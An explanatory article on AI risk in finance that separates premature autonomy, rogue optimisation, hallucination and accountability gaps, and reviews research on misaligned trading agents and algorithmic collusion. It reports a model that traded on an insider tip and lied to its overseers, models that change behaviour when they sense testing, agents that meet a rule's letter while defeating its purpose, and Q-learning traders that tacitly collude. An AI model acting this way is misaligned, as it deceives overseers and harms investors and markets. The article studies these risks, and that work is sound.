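# Four failure modes of AI in finance: premature autonomy, rogue optimisation, hallucination and the accountability gap

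## The four failures and how they differ

Banks, insurers, fund managers and the finance departments of other companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to score loan applicants, flag suspicious payments, trade securities, answer customers and, increasingly, move money. These systems can fail in at least four ways, which people often lump together as "black-box" risk. Premature autonomy is when a firm lets a system act alone before the system is fit to. Rogue optimisation is when a system hits a narrow target at the expense of the wider portfolio, firm or market. Hallucination is when a system states a falsehood as fact. The accountability gap is when there is nobody to hold fairly and effectively to account after a loss. The four often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

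### The systems concerned

The oldest of these systems still in wide use is the predictive model. A lender's model, for example, learns from past loans how the facts about an applicant relate to repayment or default, and applies that relation to new applicants. Fraud detection does the same with payments. The model produces a score, which a person or a rule turns into a decision.

Some trading systems use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error: the system learns the actions that earn the most reward. In the standard formulation, which Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, set out in a survey of the research, training searches for the policy (a rule that assigns an action to each market situation) with the highest expected value of

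R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here Rₜ is the reward in period t, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. In trading, the reward is typically the return divided by its volatility, a measure of how widely returns swing. A 2% return therefore counts four times as much when volatility is 1% as when it is 4%. A system's objective is the quantity that designers or users set it to maximise or minimise. In this case it is the sum above, which includes the rest of the firm's business only if a designer adds it.

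A large language model learns from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and it writes new text by making such predictions repeatedly. Financial firms use these models to summarise documents, support customers and write code. The models are also the core of most current AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal using tools such as payment or trading interfaces. According to Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024), in the Bank for International Settlements working paper *Intelligent financial system*, a language model becomes an agent when it is given planning, long-term memory and, typically, access to outside tools. A conventional trading algorithm executes a fixed strategy, whereas an agent, as Aldridge and colleagues describe it, would watch the market, adapt its strategy to new conditions and run its own risk controls, with human managers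 setting the overall goals.

It is hard to say how much of this firms already do. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reported in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most uses served internal operations and compliance, but complained that authorities had only irregular snapshots of adoption. A more recent article in the payments trade press, PYMNTS's *Why CFOs Are Letting AI Agents Touch Their Cash*, describes treasury systems that move a company's cash on their own within rules its chief financial officer sets, and pass larger decisions to a person. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects this kind of "bounded autonomy" to be the normal arrangement in the near term.

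### Why opacity is a separate matter

A black box is a system whose users cannot follow or check how it gets from input to output. Many machine-learning models are black boxes because they combine a great many inputs in non-linear ways, and a lender may be unable to work out why its own model refused a loan. Bank supervisors worried about this long before language models. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, warned that a black box that bank staff do not understand well gives no confidence in the bank's estimates of default (cited in Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, *Managing explanations*, 2025).

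Still, opacity is unlikely to be the cause of the four failures. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the American stock market crash of October 1987 in large part to portfolio insurance, a strategy in which computer models automatically placed sell orders once prices fell below a set level. The selling pushed prices down, which set off more selling. Yet anyone with access to those rules could have read them. Conversely, an opaque fraud model may catch fraud accurately for years.

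Opacity hides a failure and so allows it to continue. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an example from international insurance supervisors in which a complex model may underprice risks without anyone noticing until the insurer's profits and balance sheet suffer. The underpricing is the failure, and opacity explains why it can last. Opacity also hides fabricated figures, which look genuine on the page, and trading systems that improve their own results by shifting risk onto another desk. A firm that cannot read a system's rules has only test results and a track record as grounds for trusting it, and after a loss the firm will struggle to reconstruct what happened.

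Experts disagree about how hard regulators should press for explanations. Some techniques estimate how much each input contributed to an output, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that the results can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading. They would accept less explainable models that perform better, given adequate safeguards. The economist Jon Danielsson, in *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, goes further, arguing that authorities should stop demanding explainable models, a demand he regards as a holdover from pre-AI concerns. Whether or not he is right, even a perfect explanation of a model would not correct a bad objective or establish who is responsible.

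Commercial writing tends to blur the differences between these failures. In TechRadar's *The AI governance gap*, the chief technology officer of an accounting-software company uses "black box AI" to describe unverifiable recommendations, automation that bypasses approval, and changes that nobody can trace to an approver. The audit trail that the article recommends would help a finance department trace changes, but not determine whether the system was pursuing the right goal.

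### Four questions that separate the failures

A case is premature autonomy if the firm lacked good grounds for letting the system take the action, and rogue optimisation if the system was given the wrong objective. It is hallucination if the system made a false statement, and an accountability gap if no one has to answer for the result.

Premature autonomy means letting a system act without approval before its reliability and the firm's ability to stop it justify doing so. The usual safeguard is to require a person to authorise an action before the system takes it. Dropping that requirement is not always premature, since banks have long let software decline card payments without asking anyone. Whether it is premature depends on the grounds, which can be weaker than they look. Patel (2026), in *It's still not magic*, a report for the London Foundation for Banking & Finance, points out that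 a "human in the loop" controls nothing without the time, expertise, authority and confidence to challenge the system. Danielsson (2025), in the slide presentation *AI and financial stability*, argues that firms cannot simply turn off a system on which their other systems depend, because the shutdown might do more damage than the fault. The presentation does not report this as a finding, but a firm that relies on an off switch should at least have tested it. Premature autonomy is the most specific to agents of the four failures. FinRegLab (2025), in *The Next Wave Arrives*, treats some problems of governance, accountability and fairness as common to agents and other AI, but treats executing large transactions on other people's behalf as a distinct challenge.

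Rogue optimisation is the successful pursuit of a narrow objective in a way that harms the wider portfolio, firm or market. The word "rogue" misleads a little, since the system does what its objective rewards. Aldasoro and colleagues worry that a capable agent with a single goal, such as profit, will disregard anything nobody spelled out, including what a decent human trader would keep in mind, such as not shifting risk onto others. Writing the regulations into its instructions may not be enough, because an agent can satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. A system that merely loses money at its own task is a different case, which ordinary performance monitoring should catch.

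Hallucination is false or unsupported output stated as fact. An interest rate that a model makes up is a hallucination even if it happens to be right, because the next one may be wrong. Some economists use the term more broadly. VoxEU's *How AI can undermine financial stability* also includes confident advice on matters where the system has little data, which is common in finance.

An accountability gap exists when no identifiable person or institution can fairly and effectively be held to account for an automated loss. A clerk who clicks "approve" on four hundred transfers an hour is easy to identify, but it would be unfair to blame the clerk for missing a bad one. A vendor may deserve blame but be impossible to hold effectively to account because its contract caps its liability at a year's fees. The obvious candidate is the deploying firm, the financial institution that uses the system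 rather than the vendor that built it, though philosophers dispute what responsibility for such a loss requires.

Premature autonomy, rogue optimisation and hallucination describe what a system does or how a firm deploys it. An accountability gap lies in the contracts, job descriptions and laws around the system, so testing the software cannot reveal it.

### An invented example: the treasury agent

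In a hypothetical manufacturing group, the parent company holds £40 million in cash for itself and its subsidiaries. It also has a credit line, which lets it borrow from a bank on request up to a limit. An amendment has cut that limit from £30 million to £10 million. The group's treasury agent has only one objective, which is to raise the interest earned on the parent's balance. It reads the old agreement, reports £30 million of available credit, and on that basis moves £35 million into a 90-day deposit that pays one percentage point a year more than the current account. The move will earn about £86,000 in extra interest.

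On Friday a subsidiary has to pay its suppliers £20 million. The group can raise only £15 million, from the £5 million it kept and the £10 million the bank will actually lend. The treasurer believed that a transfer of this size needed a signature, but the IT department had disabled that check during an update, on the vendor's advice and without testing the agent. The vendor's contract disclaims responsibility for settings, and the log lists the approver as "system".

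All four failures are present here. Changing the facts isolates each one.

Hallucination can occur without the other three failures. Suppose the agent only drafts a morning note for the treasurer, who decides every transfer, and the agent's objective includes keeping enough cash in every subsidiary. The agent writes that the credit limit is £30 million. The treasurer checks the bank's letter, finds that the limit is £10 million, and leaves the cash where it is.

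In a case of rogue optimisation alone, the agent reports the limit correctly, and the treasurer approves each transfer and answers for it. But the agent's objective is still to earn interest on the parent's balance, and the proposal on her screen shows only the parent's account. She approves the £35 million deposit, and the subsidiary falls £5 million short. Her approval gives no protection because the proposal leaves out the subsidiary, just as the objective does.

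Premature autonomy can occur without the other three failures. Suppose the figures are right, the objective covers the whole group and the treasurer is answerable by name. But after only three days of trials, the group lets the agent send payments of any size, with no way to recall them. For a month every payment is sound and nobody loses money. The failure has still happened, because the group had no good grounds for the permission when it gave it. By the same reasoning, if a well-tested agent working within tight limits causes a loss, that may just be bad luck.

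An accountability gap can occur without the other three failures. In this case, the group tests the agent for a year, sets sensible limits and chooses the right objective, and the agent's figures are all correct. Then a large customer defaults without warning, and a subsidiary half owned by an outside partner runs short of cash and pays a penalty. The partner asks who will compensate it for its share. The group refers the partner to the vendor, which points to the contract, and the manager who was responsible for the agent has left and not been replaced.

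### Other ways of dividing the risks

This fourfold grouping is a working classification with no known originator, and the better-known lists divide the subject differently. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, start from the known weaknesses of the financial system and ask how AI could aggravate them. They name four channels: malicious use; misinformation, by which they mean users who depend on AI without understanding its limits; misalignment, where a system ranks objectives in a way its operators did not want; and a market structure with a few dominant AI suppliers. The FSB's list of 2024 consists of dependence on third parties, correlated markets, cyber risk, and model risk together with data quality and governance. Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. Patel has nine risks. The nearest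 matches are rough:

| | Danielsson and Uthemann | FSB | Patel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature autonomy | Overreliance, within misinformation | Governance that lags behind adoption | Rushed or poorly managed adoption |
| Rogue optimisation | Misalignment | Misaligned systems, outside the main four | Bias and social harm, in part |
| Hallucination | Misinformation | Model risk | Misleading outputs and hallucinations |
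| Accountability gap | No channel, but a concern about regulators' own AI | Governance, in part | Regulatory gaps, in part |
| *Omitted:* malicious use | Malicious use | Cyber risk, fraud and disinformation | Cyber threats and privacy breaches |
| *Omitted:* few suppliers | Market structure | Third-party dependence | Shared dependencies and contagion |

The four questions don't cover attacks on the system or abuse of it, and both omissions are serious. Danielsson and Uthemann expect the most common abuse to come from employees of financial institutions who stay within the law while acting against their employer's interests. When Patel's organisation surveyed 78 senior practitioners and observers, they ranked cyber threats and privacy breaches first among AI risks and misleading outputs second. The survey is small and measures only opinion, but it suggests that the four categories leave out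 what worries the industry most.

Dependence on a few suppliers also falls outside the grouping, in this case because it need not involve a mistake by any one firm. Training a language model from scratch costs too much for most financial institutions, so they generally build on other companies' models, and the FSB found the markets for the necessary chips and cloud services highly concentrated. If a hundred companies ran their treasuries on one vendor's agent and the service failed on payday, they might all miss their payments even if each had satisfactory answers to the four questions. The London School of Economics' Systemic Risk Centre (2025) wants supervisors to monitor vendor concentration for similar reasons. The grouping suits the narrower question of what went wrong at a particular firm and who could have prevented it.

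Each failure is studied through a different kind of evidence. Researchers can study rogue optimisation with economic theory and in simulated markets, where they set a narrow objective and observe the results, but this approach is less realistic. In *Monsters in the deep*, a Bank of England speech of May 2024, Hall stressed that the dangers he described concerned possible future trading agents, not anything he saw in the market. Testers can measure hallucination by comparing an answer with the document it should have come from. Evidence on premature autonomy comes from surveys and loss reports, though loss reports miss firms that have so far avoided a loss by luck. Evidence on accountability comes from legal argument and decided cases, which can show who had to pay for a loss but not how often such losses occur.

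## Why an agent can meet its target and harm the portfolio

The chief investment officer of a large pension fund usually divides its money among managers, perhaps one for shares and another for bonds, who each invest separately. Economists call this decentralised investment management. They have long known that the fund as a whole can do poorly even when each manager does well by their own measure, and the same reasoning applies when the managers are AI agents.

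*Optimal Decentralized Investment Management* (van Binsbergen, Brandt and Koijen, 2008) argues that a fund can end up much worse off when its chief investment officer delegates each asset class to a separate manager. The fund is less diversified because each manager spreads risk within one asset class and ignores how the classes move together. The chief investment officer also cannot observe how much risk a manager is willing to take. Their horizons may differ too, since a manager may be thinking of this year's bonus when the fund has pensions to pay in 2060.

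*The Efficiency of Decentralized Investment Management Systems*, a theoretical paper, proves within one model of investor choice that decentralised management is efficient, and so avoids this loss, if and only if asset returns meet certain restrictions on their covariances, which measure how returns move together. Otherwise, it generally produces worse portfolios than a single central decision-maker would. Even when these restrictions are met, managers should generally act as if they minded risk less than the institution does, and should become more cautious as their own portfolios grow. If designers fixed an agent's appetite for risk when it managed $10m, that setting may therefore be wrong at $500m.

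Pension funds have still moved towards decentralisation. *Decentralized investment management*, a study of pension sponsors and their managers, finds that sponsors switched from generalists to specialists, and from one manager in each asset class to several competing ones, accepting more coordination problems in doing so. Giving each manager a narrow objective can be a sensible trade-off if someone oversees the whole portfolio.

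### Two strategies and one book

In an invented example, a trading firm's existing positions, its "book", have an expected annual profit of $50m and a standard deviation, the usual measure of volatility, of $100m. The ratio of expected profit to standard deviation is 0.50. Trading systems typically maximise this kind of reward. It is close to the Sharpe ratio, which first subtracts what the money could have earned without risk. That ratio is named after the economist William Sharpe, whose presidential address to the American Finance Association was *Decentralized Investment Management* (1980).

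The firm adds an agent that can run either of two strategies, which differ mainly in their correlation with the existing book. A correlation of 1 means two sets of profits rise and fall together in fixed proportion, 0 means they have no linear relation, and a negative correlation means one tends to gain when the other loses.

| | Expected profit | Standard deviation | Ratio | Correlation with the book |
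|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing book | $50m | $100m | 0.50 | |
| Strategy A alone | $8m | $20m | 0.40 | 0.9 |
| Strategy B alone | $6m | $20m | 0.30 | −0.3 |
| Book with A | $58m | $118.3m | 0.49 | |
| Book with B | $56m | $95.9m | 0.58 | |

Expected profits simply add up, but standard deviations do not. If ρ is the correlation, the combined standard deviation in millions is

√(100² + 20² + 2 × ρ × 100 × 20)

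which comes to 118.3 for A and 95.9 for B.

An agent that maximises its own ratio picks A, which leaves the firm with a worse ratio than it had before it bought the agent. A raises the firm's expected profit by $8m, but scaling up the existing book by 18.3% would have raised it more, to $59.2m, with the same standard deviation of $118.3m. The agent's own performance report would still show that it had chosen the better strategy.

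The general rule follows from what happens when the firm adds a very small amount of a strategy. Profit rises in proportion to the strategy's expected profit. Risk rises in proportion to the strategy's standard deviation multiplied by its correlation with the book, because only the part that moves with the book matters at first. The firm's ratio therefore improves only if

strategy's own ratio > correlation × book's ratio

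A's hurdle is 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45, so its ratio of 0.40 falls short. B's hurdle is −0.15, which it clears easily. B would improve the firm's ratio even if it lost a little money on average, as insurance does. An agent cannot calculate the right-hand side of this rule from its own results, because both numbers in it depend on what the rest of the firm holds.

### Charging the agent for risk

The firm can supply the missing information by charging the agent for the risk it adds. The firm's existing book earns $0.50 for each dollar of standard deviation, so the firm charges the agent $0.50 for each dollar it adds to the firm's standard deviation. Strategy A adds $18.3m and incurs a charge of $9.2m, which turns its $8m profit into a loss of $1.2m. Strategy B lowers the firm's standard deviation by $4.1m and earns a credit of $2.0m, which raises its profit from $6m to $8.0m. An agent that maximises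 profit after the charge therefore picks B, even without data on the firm's other desks.

This is a good remedy as long as the correlations are right. The firm has to estimate them from past data, and most past data come from quiet times. Danielsson writes in *AI and stability* that the financial system produces vast amounts of data every day, but nearly all of it describes ordinary outcomes rather than the extreme ones of a crisis. In a crisis, investors who need cash sell whatever they can, so assets that used to move independently fall together.

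If B's correlation with the book jumps from −0.3 to 0.8 in a crisis, the combined standard deviation becomes $116.6m and the ratio drops to 0.48, lower than with no agent. The firm should then be charging B $8.3m, but is instead paying it a credit of $2.0m. Any correlation above about 0.54 makes B harmful. This calculation understates the harm, because it assumes that B's expected profit and volatility stay the same in the crisis.

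An agent that searches for strategies will make the problem worse. Among thousands of candidates, some will show a low correlation only by chance in the years sampled, and the risk charge makes those look especially profitable. If the firm assumed a correlation of 0.8 for everything to be safe, it would reject B along with every genuine hedge.

Designers can choose a reasonable objective and the system can still learn a different one that fits the same training data. Computer scientists call this inner misalignment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper by the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier for the Jackson Hole symposium of central bankers and economists, gives a hypothetical example. A trading system learns to maximise risk-adjusted returns from data covering decades of falling interest rates. Long-term bonds gain value when rates fall, so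 holding them was the right policy throughout the training period, and holding them may become what the system in effect pursues. It would then keep holding them when rates rise and the bonds lose value.

### Goodhart's law and the incomplete list

A correlation from past data is a proxy for how a strategy will behave when everything else is losing money, which is what the firm cares about. Most targets are also proxies. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good guide to performance once it becomes a target.

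Brunnermeier illustrates the law with value-at-risk, a measure that regulators and banks use to limit trading losses. A bank's one-day value-at-risk at 99% is the loss it expects to exceed on only one day in a hundred. The measure does not show how much the bank could lose on that day. An agent told to maximise returns within a value-at-risk limit may therefore collect positions that lose money rarely but catastrophically.

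Suppose a trade earns $100,000 on 99.1% of days and loses $50m on the other 0.9%. Because losses occur on fewer than one day in a hundred, the trade's 99% value-at-risk shows no loss. On average the trade loses about $350,000 a day, yet it has a 57% chance of getting through a quarter of 63 trading days without a loss. In such a quarter, accurate records would show steady profits and no measured risk.

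This is one way such systems differ from the human rogue traders to whom people sometimes compare them. Brunnermeier mentions Nick Leeson at Barings, Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale and Kweku Adoboli at UBS, who all used deception to violate their mandates. In his Jackson Hole slides, he nonetheless calls the rogue trader a precursor of AI agents, because of a "narrow interpretation of mandate". The comparison is loose, because Leeson's employer could have caught him by enforcing its rules, whereas the trade above complies with the rule.

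A designer can and should add many of the missing constraints to the objective, but cannot add them all. Some concern situations that nobody has foreseen. Others use words such as "fair" or "suitable", which the designer has to turn into something a computer can measure, and Goodhart's law then applies to the new measure. Very general instructions do not solve this problem either. Danielsson argues that "keep the system safe" is too broad, because people fill the gaps in such an instruction with intuition, education and collective judgement, and current AI cannot.

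Even a listed constraint needs a weight. If the objective deducts $1m for each detected breach and supervisors detect one in ten, any breach that earns more than $100,000 raises the expected score. An outright ban needs no weight, but an agent may follow its wording and defeat its purpose, or simply break it. Danielsson cites a 2024 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model was told to obey securities law and to maximise profit. It received a private tip, traded on it illegally, and lied to its overseers.

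Human traders have a further reason to hold back, since breaching a limit can lead to dismissal or prosecution. The Systemic Risk Centre points out that fines, damaged reputations and clawed-back bonuses do not deter an algorithm. These penalties still matter to the bank, which decides what the algorithm maximises. But supervisors now have to influence a bank that must control a system it may not understand.

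One proposal is to leave the objective incomplete on purpose. Brunnermeier, drawing on work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a system that treats its stated reward and instructions as evidence about what people want, and tries to infer the rest from their behaviour. Such a system has a reason to accept correction, because correction gives it more information about what people want, while a system that takes its objective as complete has no such reason. In finance, Brunnermeier would have the system infer the preferences of regulators and central banks from their actions. But he also warns that AI systems could learn the authorities' habits in order to exploit them. The same knowledge would serve both purposes, so whether a system defers to the regulator or games it would still depend on its objective.

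The theory applies most closely to systems that maximise an explicit score, such as trading agents that use reinforcement learning. Brunnermeier notes that many current agents, including those that use language models, do not maximise a single number without restraint. Their training, instructions, permissions and monitoring also shape what they do.

### When every firm protects itself

The harm described so far stays within one firm, whose managers would want to correct it if they knew. In a market crisis, an agent may do exactly what its whole firm wants and still harm others outside it.

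Financial institutions normally try to maximise profit, but in a crisis they try to survive. The Systemic Risk Centre treats this switch as what makes a crisis. Danielsson says institutions then choose between running (selling, calling in loans, withdrawing funds) and staying. If they must sell into a falling market to survive, each wants to sell first, because the last to act faces bankruptcy.

Suppose two funds each hold $100m of the same bonds, and each owes its lenders $85m. Then prices fall. If only one fund sells, it gets $95m, while the other is left with bonds worth $80m and goes bankrupt. If both sell, each gets $87m. If neither sells, the price recovers and each has bonds worth $98m.

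Let q be the probability that the other fund sells. In millions of dollars, holding is worth 98 − 18q on average, and selling is worth 95 − 8q. A fund that maximises expected value sells only if q is above 30%. A fund that maximises its chance of survival sells if there is any chance that the other will, because selling always leaves it able to pay its debts. Two such funds may both sell and end up with $87m each, although both would have had $98m if they had held.

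If the shock is milder, a fund that holds while the other sells is left with $90m. If both sell, each gets $92m. No outcome leads to bankruptcy, and selling is the better choice only if q is above 60%. This agrees with Danielsson's view that AI can also stabilise markets. When a shock is small, systems that quickly work out that holding is best will limit the fall in prices.

Similar models make both funds more likely to make the same choice. If the two funds use one vendor's model and feed it the same data, a fund whose model recommends selling can be fairly sure that the other's does too. Its q is then close to 1, so it will sell even if it cares only about expected value. If the model recommends holding, q is close to 0 and both hold. The Systemic Risk Centre expects this pattern across the market, with smaller price movements from day to day and more extreme ones under stress. It adds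 that models from different vendors may also act together if the vendors update them at the same time.

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) study these effects with a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically what each party does given what it expects of the others. They find that AI amplifies existing weaknesses in the financial system, such as heavy borrowing and shortages of cash, and makes crises faster and more severe. This is a result of the model, which cannot establish whether real trading systems are fast enough and similar enough to behave as it assumes. Danielsson's forecast that crises may take minutes or hours, rather than the days or weeks they once took, is also a conjecture, though a reasonable one.

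Sharing a model can make firms' losses correlated, which limits how much risk is reduced by spreading it across more firms. Take 100 firms whose losses have the same standard deviation. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the average loss is a tenth of a single firm's. If a shared model gives every pair of firms a correlation of 0.25, it is about half, and it is still about half with a thousand firms. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a related result for groups of agents that share one underlying model. They show that the average loss in the worst cases has a minimum that persists however large the group becomes. Both work in the Federal Reserve System, though the paper gives only their own views.

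They conclude that the authorities must limit dependence on any single model in advance, since monitoring cannot remove this minimum. Their proof that detection cannot replace prevention against irreversible harm is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on the assumption that a reviewer cannot intercept the irreversible action. A reviewer can intercept large payments if a bank holds them for an hour before releasing them. They also describe their numbers as illustrative and leave fitting the model to real markets as an open problem.

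A firm has no reason to charge its agent for losses that fall on people outside the firm, so a risk charge set by each firm would not solve these problems. Supervisors would have to impose the charge.

### Could anyone tell?

The remedies so far depend on someone being able to see that an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. Brunnermeier's Jackson Hole paper argues that this may become impossible.

Brunnermeier starts from the familiar problem of asymmetric information, in which a borrower knows more than the bank about whether the loan will be repaid. Banks manage this with contracts, collateral and audits, which work because both sides understand the same things by "default" and "profit" and differ only in what they know. Brunnermeier thinks AI agents may create a deeper problem, which he calls asymmetric understanding. One side reliably anticipates how the other will respond, while the other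 side's best account of the first is systematically wrong. Language models learn from a vast written record of human thought and behaviour, but people have no comparable guide to the models.

In that situation, Brunnermeier argues, people can neither fully state the agent's objective in their own terms nor verify it from outside, and misalignment becomes undetectable. An audit produces records that the auditor cannot interpret. Any explanation the agent gives is another output of the same opaque process. Tests before deployment may not help much, since some models in controlled experiments have changed their behaviour in response to cues that they were being tested. Brunnermeier adds that these experiments do not establish how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. He also argues that human approval does not help, because a person who approves a trade they cannot understand becomes liable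 for it without gaining any control.

The outcome Brunnermeier worries about requires a system that people cannot understand, that understands them well, and that adjusts to what they do. Opacity alone is not enough. Drug companies sold aspirin for seven decades before anyone explained how it worked, and doctors could prescribe it safely because its effects were stable and it did not adapt to them.

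Brunnermeier's main illustration comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move that professional commentators took for a mistake but that turned out to be very strong. The example supports his claim that a machine can find what experts miss, but he also points out that the asymmetry disappeared once the commentators understood the logic of the move. It may last longer in finance, because a game of Go ends within hours with a result that everyone accepts, while a trading book can look excellent for years before anyone learns what was wrong with it.

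"Undetectable" still seems too strong as a general description. In the two-strategy example, the firm can calculate how the agent's positions correlate with the rest of the book and reject strategy A without understanding why the agent chose it. The argument is strongest where outcome measures are unreliable, as they are for rare and very large losses. But in those cases, a firm may also fail to detect a bad strategy that a person devised and explained in writing.

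Brunnermeier gives definitions, calls his policy analysis speculative, and lists a formal version of the theory as work still to do. He describes asymmetric understanding as an adverse scenario that the authorities should prepare for, but thinks the advantages of AI probably outweigh the risks. The preparations he suggests include separate trading venues for people and for AI, so that people's venues could serve as a fallback if the AI venues broke down.

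In his reply at the same meeting, *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, Raghuram Rajan of the University of Chicago doubts that the contest is between humans and AI, since each side will have humans and AI. He also asks whether people are any less prone than AI to misalignment and opacity. Finance already deals with traders with doubtful motives and obscure reasoning. To manage them, it requires capital, collateral and margins (deposits that cover possible losses), makes people bear part of the losses they cause, and limits scale and borrowing.

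This is a strong reply, particularly on capital and margins, which absorb losses whether or not anyone understands their cause. But firms usually set margins by past price movements. If the Systemic Risk Centre is right that AI will make ordinary days calmer and bad days worse, margins based on ordinary days will be too low. Making people bear losses also affects software less directly, because the software itself doesn't bear them.

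Rajan suggests that the greatest danger may be that AI systems all behave alike, as portfolio insurance programs did in 1987. He tested the idea, half in jest, by asking three chatbots to rewrite "Mary had a little lamb" more elegantly, and got three quite different results. This is weak evidence about markets, because a nursery rhyme can be rewritten in countless ways, while a fund that must raise cash by noon has few choices, and different models may well settle on the same one. Anand and colleagues, whom both Rajan and Brunnermeier cite, provide better evidence. They find that traders using Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, coordinate more than language models do. Rajan therefore thinks a variety of models offers some protection, and he wants more experience and debate before anyone changes policy.

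## Experiments with AI traders in simulated markets

Theory shows how an agent with a narrow objective could harm a firm or a market. To test whether real software would learn to do so, researchers have put trading algorithms and language models into simulated markets, where they can run the same market a thousand times and change one condition at a time. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports the best-known of these experiments, in which trading algorithms with no means of communicating learned to collude by holding back from competing with each other, and so earned more than competition would allow.

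### Why traders gain by holding back

Traders in the simulated market buy and sell a new asset each period, such as an option about to expire, which pays out its true value when the period ends. In the main version, two informed traders know that value in advance. Noise traders buy and sell at random. A third group, the information-insensitive investors, buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above, regardless of why the price has moved. They represent retail investors who follow price charts and institutions such as pension funds that hedge short-term risks. The market maker is a dealer who trades with everyone but sees the informed and noise orders only as a combined total. The dealer sets a price that keeps its own holdings small and stays close to the true value.

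An informed trader earns (v − p)x in each period, where v is the true value, p the price and x the amount bought. A larger order pushes up the price, which reduces the profit on every unit that either trader buys.

Suppose the asset is usually worth $100, its true value today is $112, and each unit the two traders buy raises the price by $1. Leaving noise aside, the formulas in the paper give these results:

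| | Units bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 each | $108 | $16 each |
| Both act as a cartel | 3 each | $106 | $18 each |
| One breaks ranks | 4.5 and 3 | $107.50 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

Buying four each is the competitive outcome because neither trader can do better by changing only its own order. Both would do better in the cartel, but each could do better still by leaving it while the other stayed.

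Dou and colleagues measure collusion on a scale from 0, for competition, to 1, for a perfect cartel. In a market with little noise and many information-insensitive investors, the AI traders averaged about 0.75 and earned profits about 10% above the competitive level. In the example, 0.75 corresponds to buying 3.5 units each, for a profit of $17.50. The profit gain is small relative to the score because even a perfect two-trader cartel earns only an eighth more than competitors do. Collusion has a larger effect on the gap between price and true value, which grows by a quarter, from $4 to $5, because the price stops at $107 rather than $108.

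### How the algorithms learn

The AI traders use Q-learning. Each keeps a table with a row for every situation it may face and a column for every order it may place. A situation consists of the last period's price, the last period's true value and the current true value. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit, now and later, from placing that order in that situation. After each trade, the algorithm updates one cell:

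new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the latest result, set at 0.01, and ρ is the discount factor, set at 0.95. The algorithm usually places the order with the highest estimate, but it sometimes places a random order to explore, less often as training goes on. Nobody tells the algorithm how the market works or that it has a rival.

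The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each experiment. A session ended only when neither trader's strategy had changed for a million periods in a row.

### Collusion through punishment

When noise is low and there are many information-insensitive investors, the algorithms learn to collude in stages. At first both place mostly random orders, and large orders earn the most against a random rival. As they explore less, both therefore place large orders. Prices then move strongly with the true value, profits are poor, and the algorithms gradually lower their estimates of what large orders earn.

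Eventually small orders look better, but only when the last price moved moderately with the true value. If both traders then place small orders, the price again moves moderately, so the same situation recurs and small orders remain profitable. After a strong price move, large orders still look best. The algorithms end up placing small orders as long as price moves are moderate and large orders after a strong one.

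Economists call the aggressive phase punishment because it makes deviating from the group's behaviour unprofitable. The algorithms choose orders using only a table that gives large orders high scores after large price moves, and nothing in the table represents a rival or an agreement.

Dou and colleagues tested this explanation by disturbing the trained traders. When they added an outside order worth 0.25% of a trader's usual order, the traders did not respond on average. Outside orders worth about 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% each set off similarly aggressive trading in the next period. The researchers also forced one trader to place a larger order for one period. That trader earned more and its rival earned less, but in the next period both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. In the most convincing test, the researchers removed the last period's price from the information the algorithms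 could use, and collusion fell to zero.

Punishment depends on prices that reveal what the traders did. In a noisy market, a high price may result only from a noise trader's large order. Prices also reveal too little when there are few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then focuses on inferring the true value from orders, and informed traders must trade cautiously to protect their advantage. The paper proves that punishment cannot sustain collusion in either case.

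### Collusion through a learning bias

Collusion appeared in those markets anyway, because of a flaw in how the algorithms learn. If an algorithm places a large buy order when noise traders also happen to buy heavily, the price jumps, the algorithm makes a large loss, and its estimate of how profitable large orders are drops sharply. It then avoids large orders, so the estimate is never corrected. If noise traders happen to sell instead, the algorithm makes a large profit and its estimate rises too high, but it keeps placing large orders and the estimate comes back down. Large orders are more exposed to noise, so both traders gradually abandon them, and each profits from the other's smaller orders.

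When the researchers forced one trader to place a larger order in a noisy market, it earned more and its rival did not react. In the next period, the trader went back to its smaller order. Dou and colleagues call this form of collusion "artificial stupidity", and the form sustained by punishment "artificial intelligence". With many information-insensitive investors, collusion is strongest when noise is very low or very high, because rising noise first weakens punishment and then strengthens the bias.

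Collusion sustained by punishment should withstand a competent analyst's scrutiny better than the other form. With α at 0.01, old results fade so quickly that each estimate in effect averages about the last 200 outcomes. By a rough calculation from the paper's settings, an analyst would need a few thousand trades of each size to detect, despite the noise, that larger orders pay better. Dou and colleagues find that collusion persists across a broad range of learning settings, so a slightly longer memory would not end it. But a firm that did the analysis could place larger orders and raise its profit without provoking its rival, so it would have every reason to do so. Under punishment, a firm has no such reason, because a larger order costs more later than it earns now.

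Both forms make prices less informative, push them further from true value, and make it harder to trade without moving the price, all at the other investors' expense. In the low-noise market, each AI trader earned about 54 per period in the model's units, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. In the noisy market, those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. Most of these losses are the ordinary cost of trading against someone better informed, since by the paper's formulas two competing traders would still have earned about 49 each.

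### Would real trading firms collude this way?

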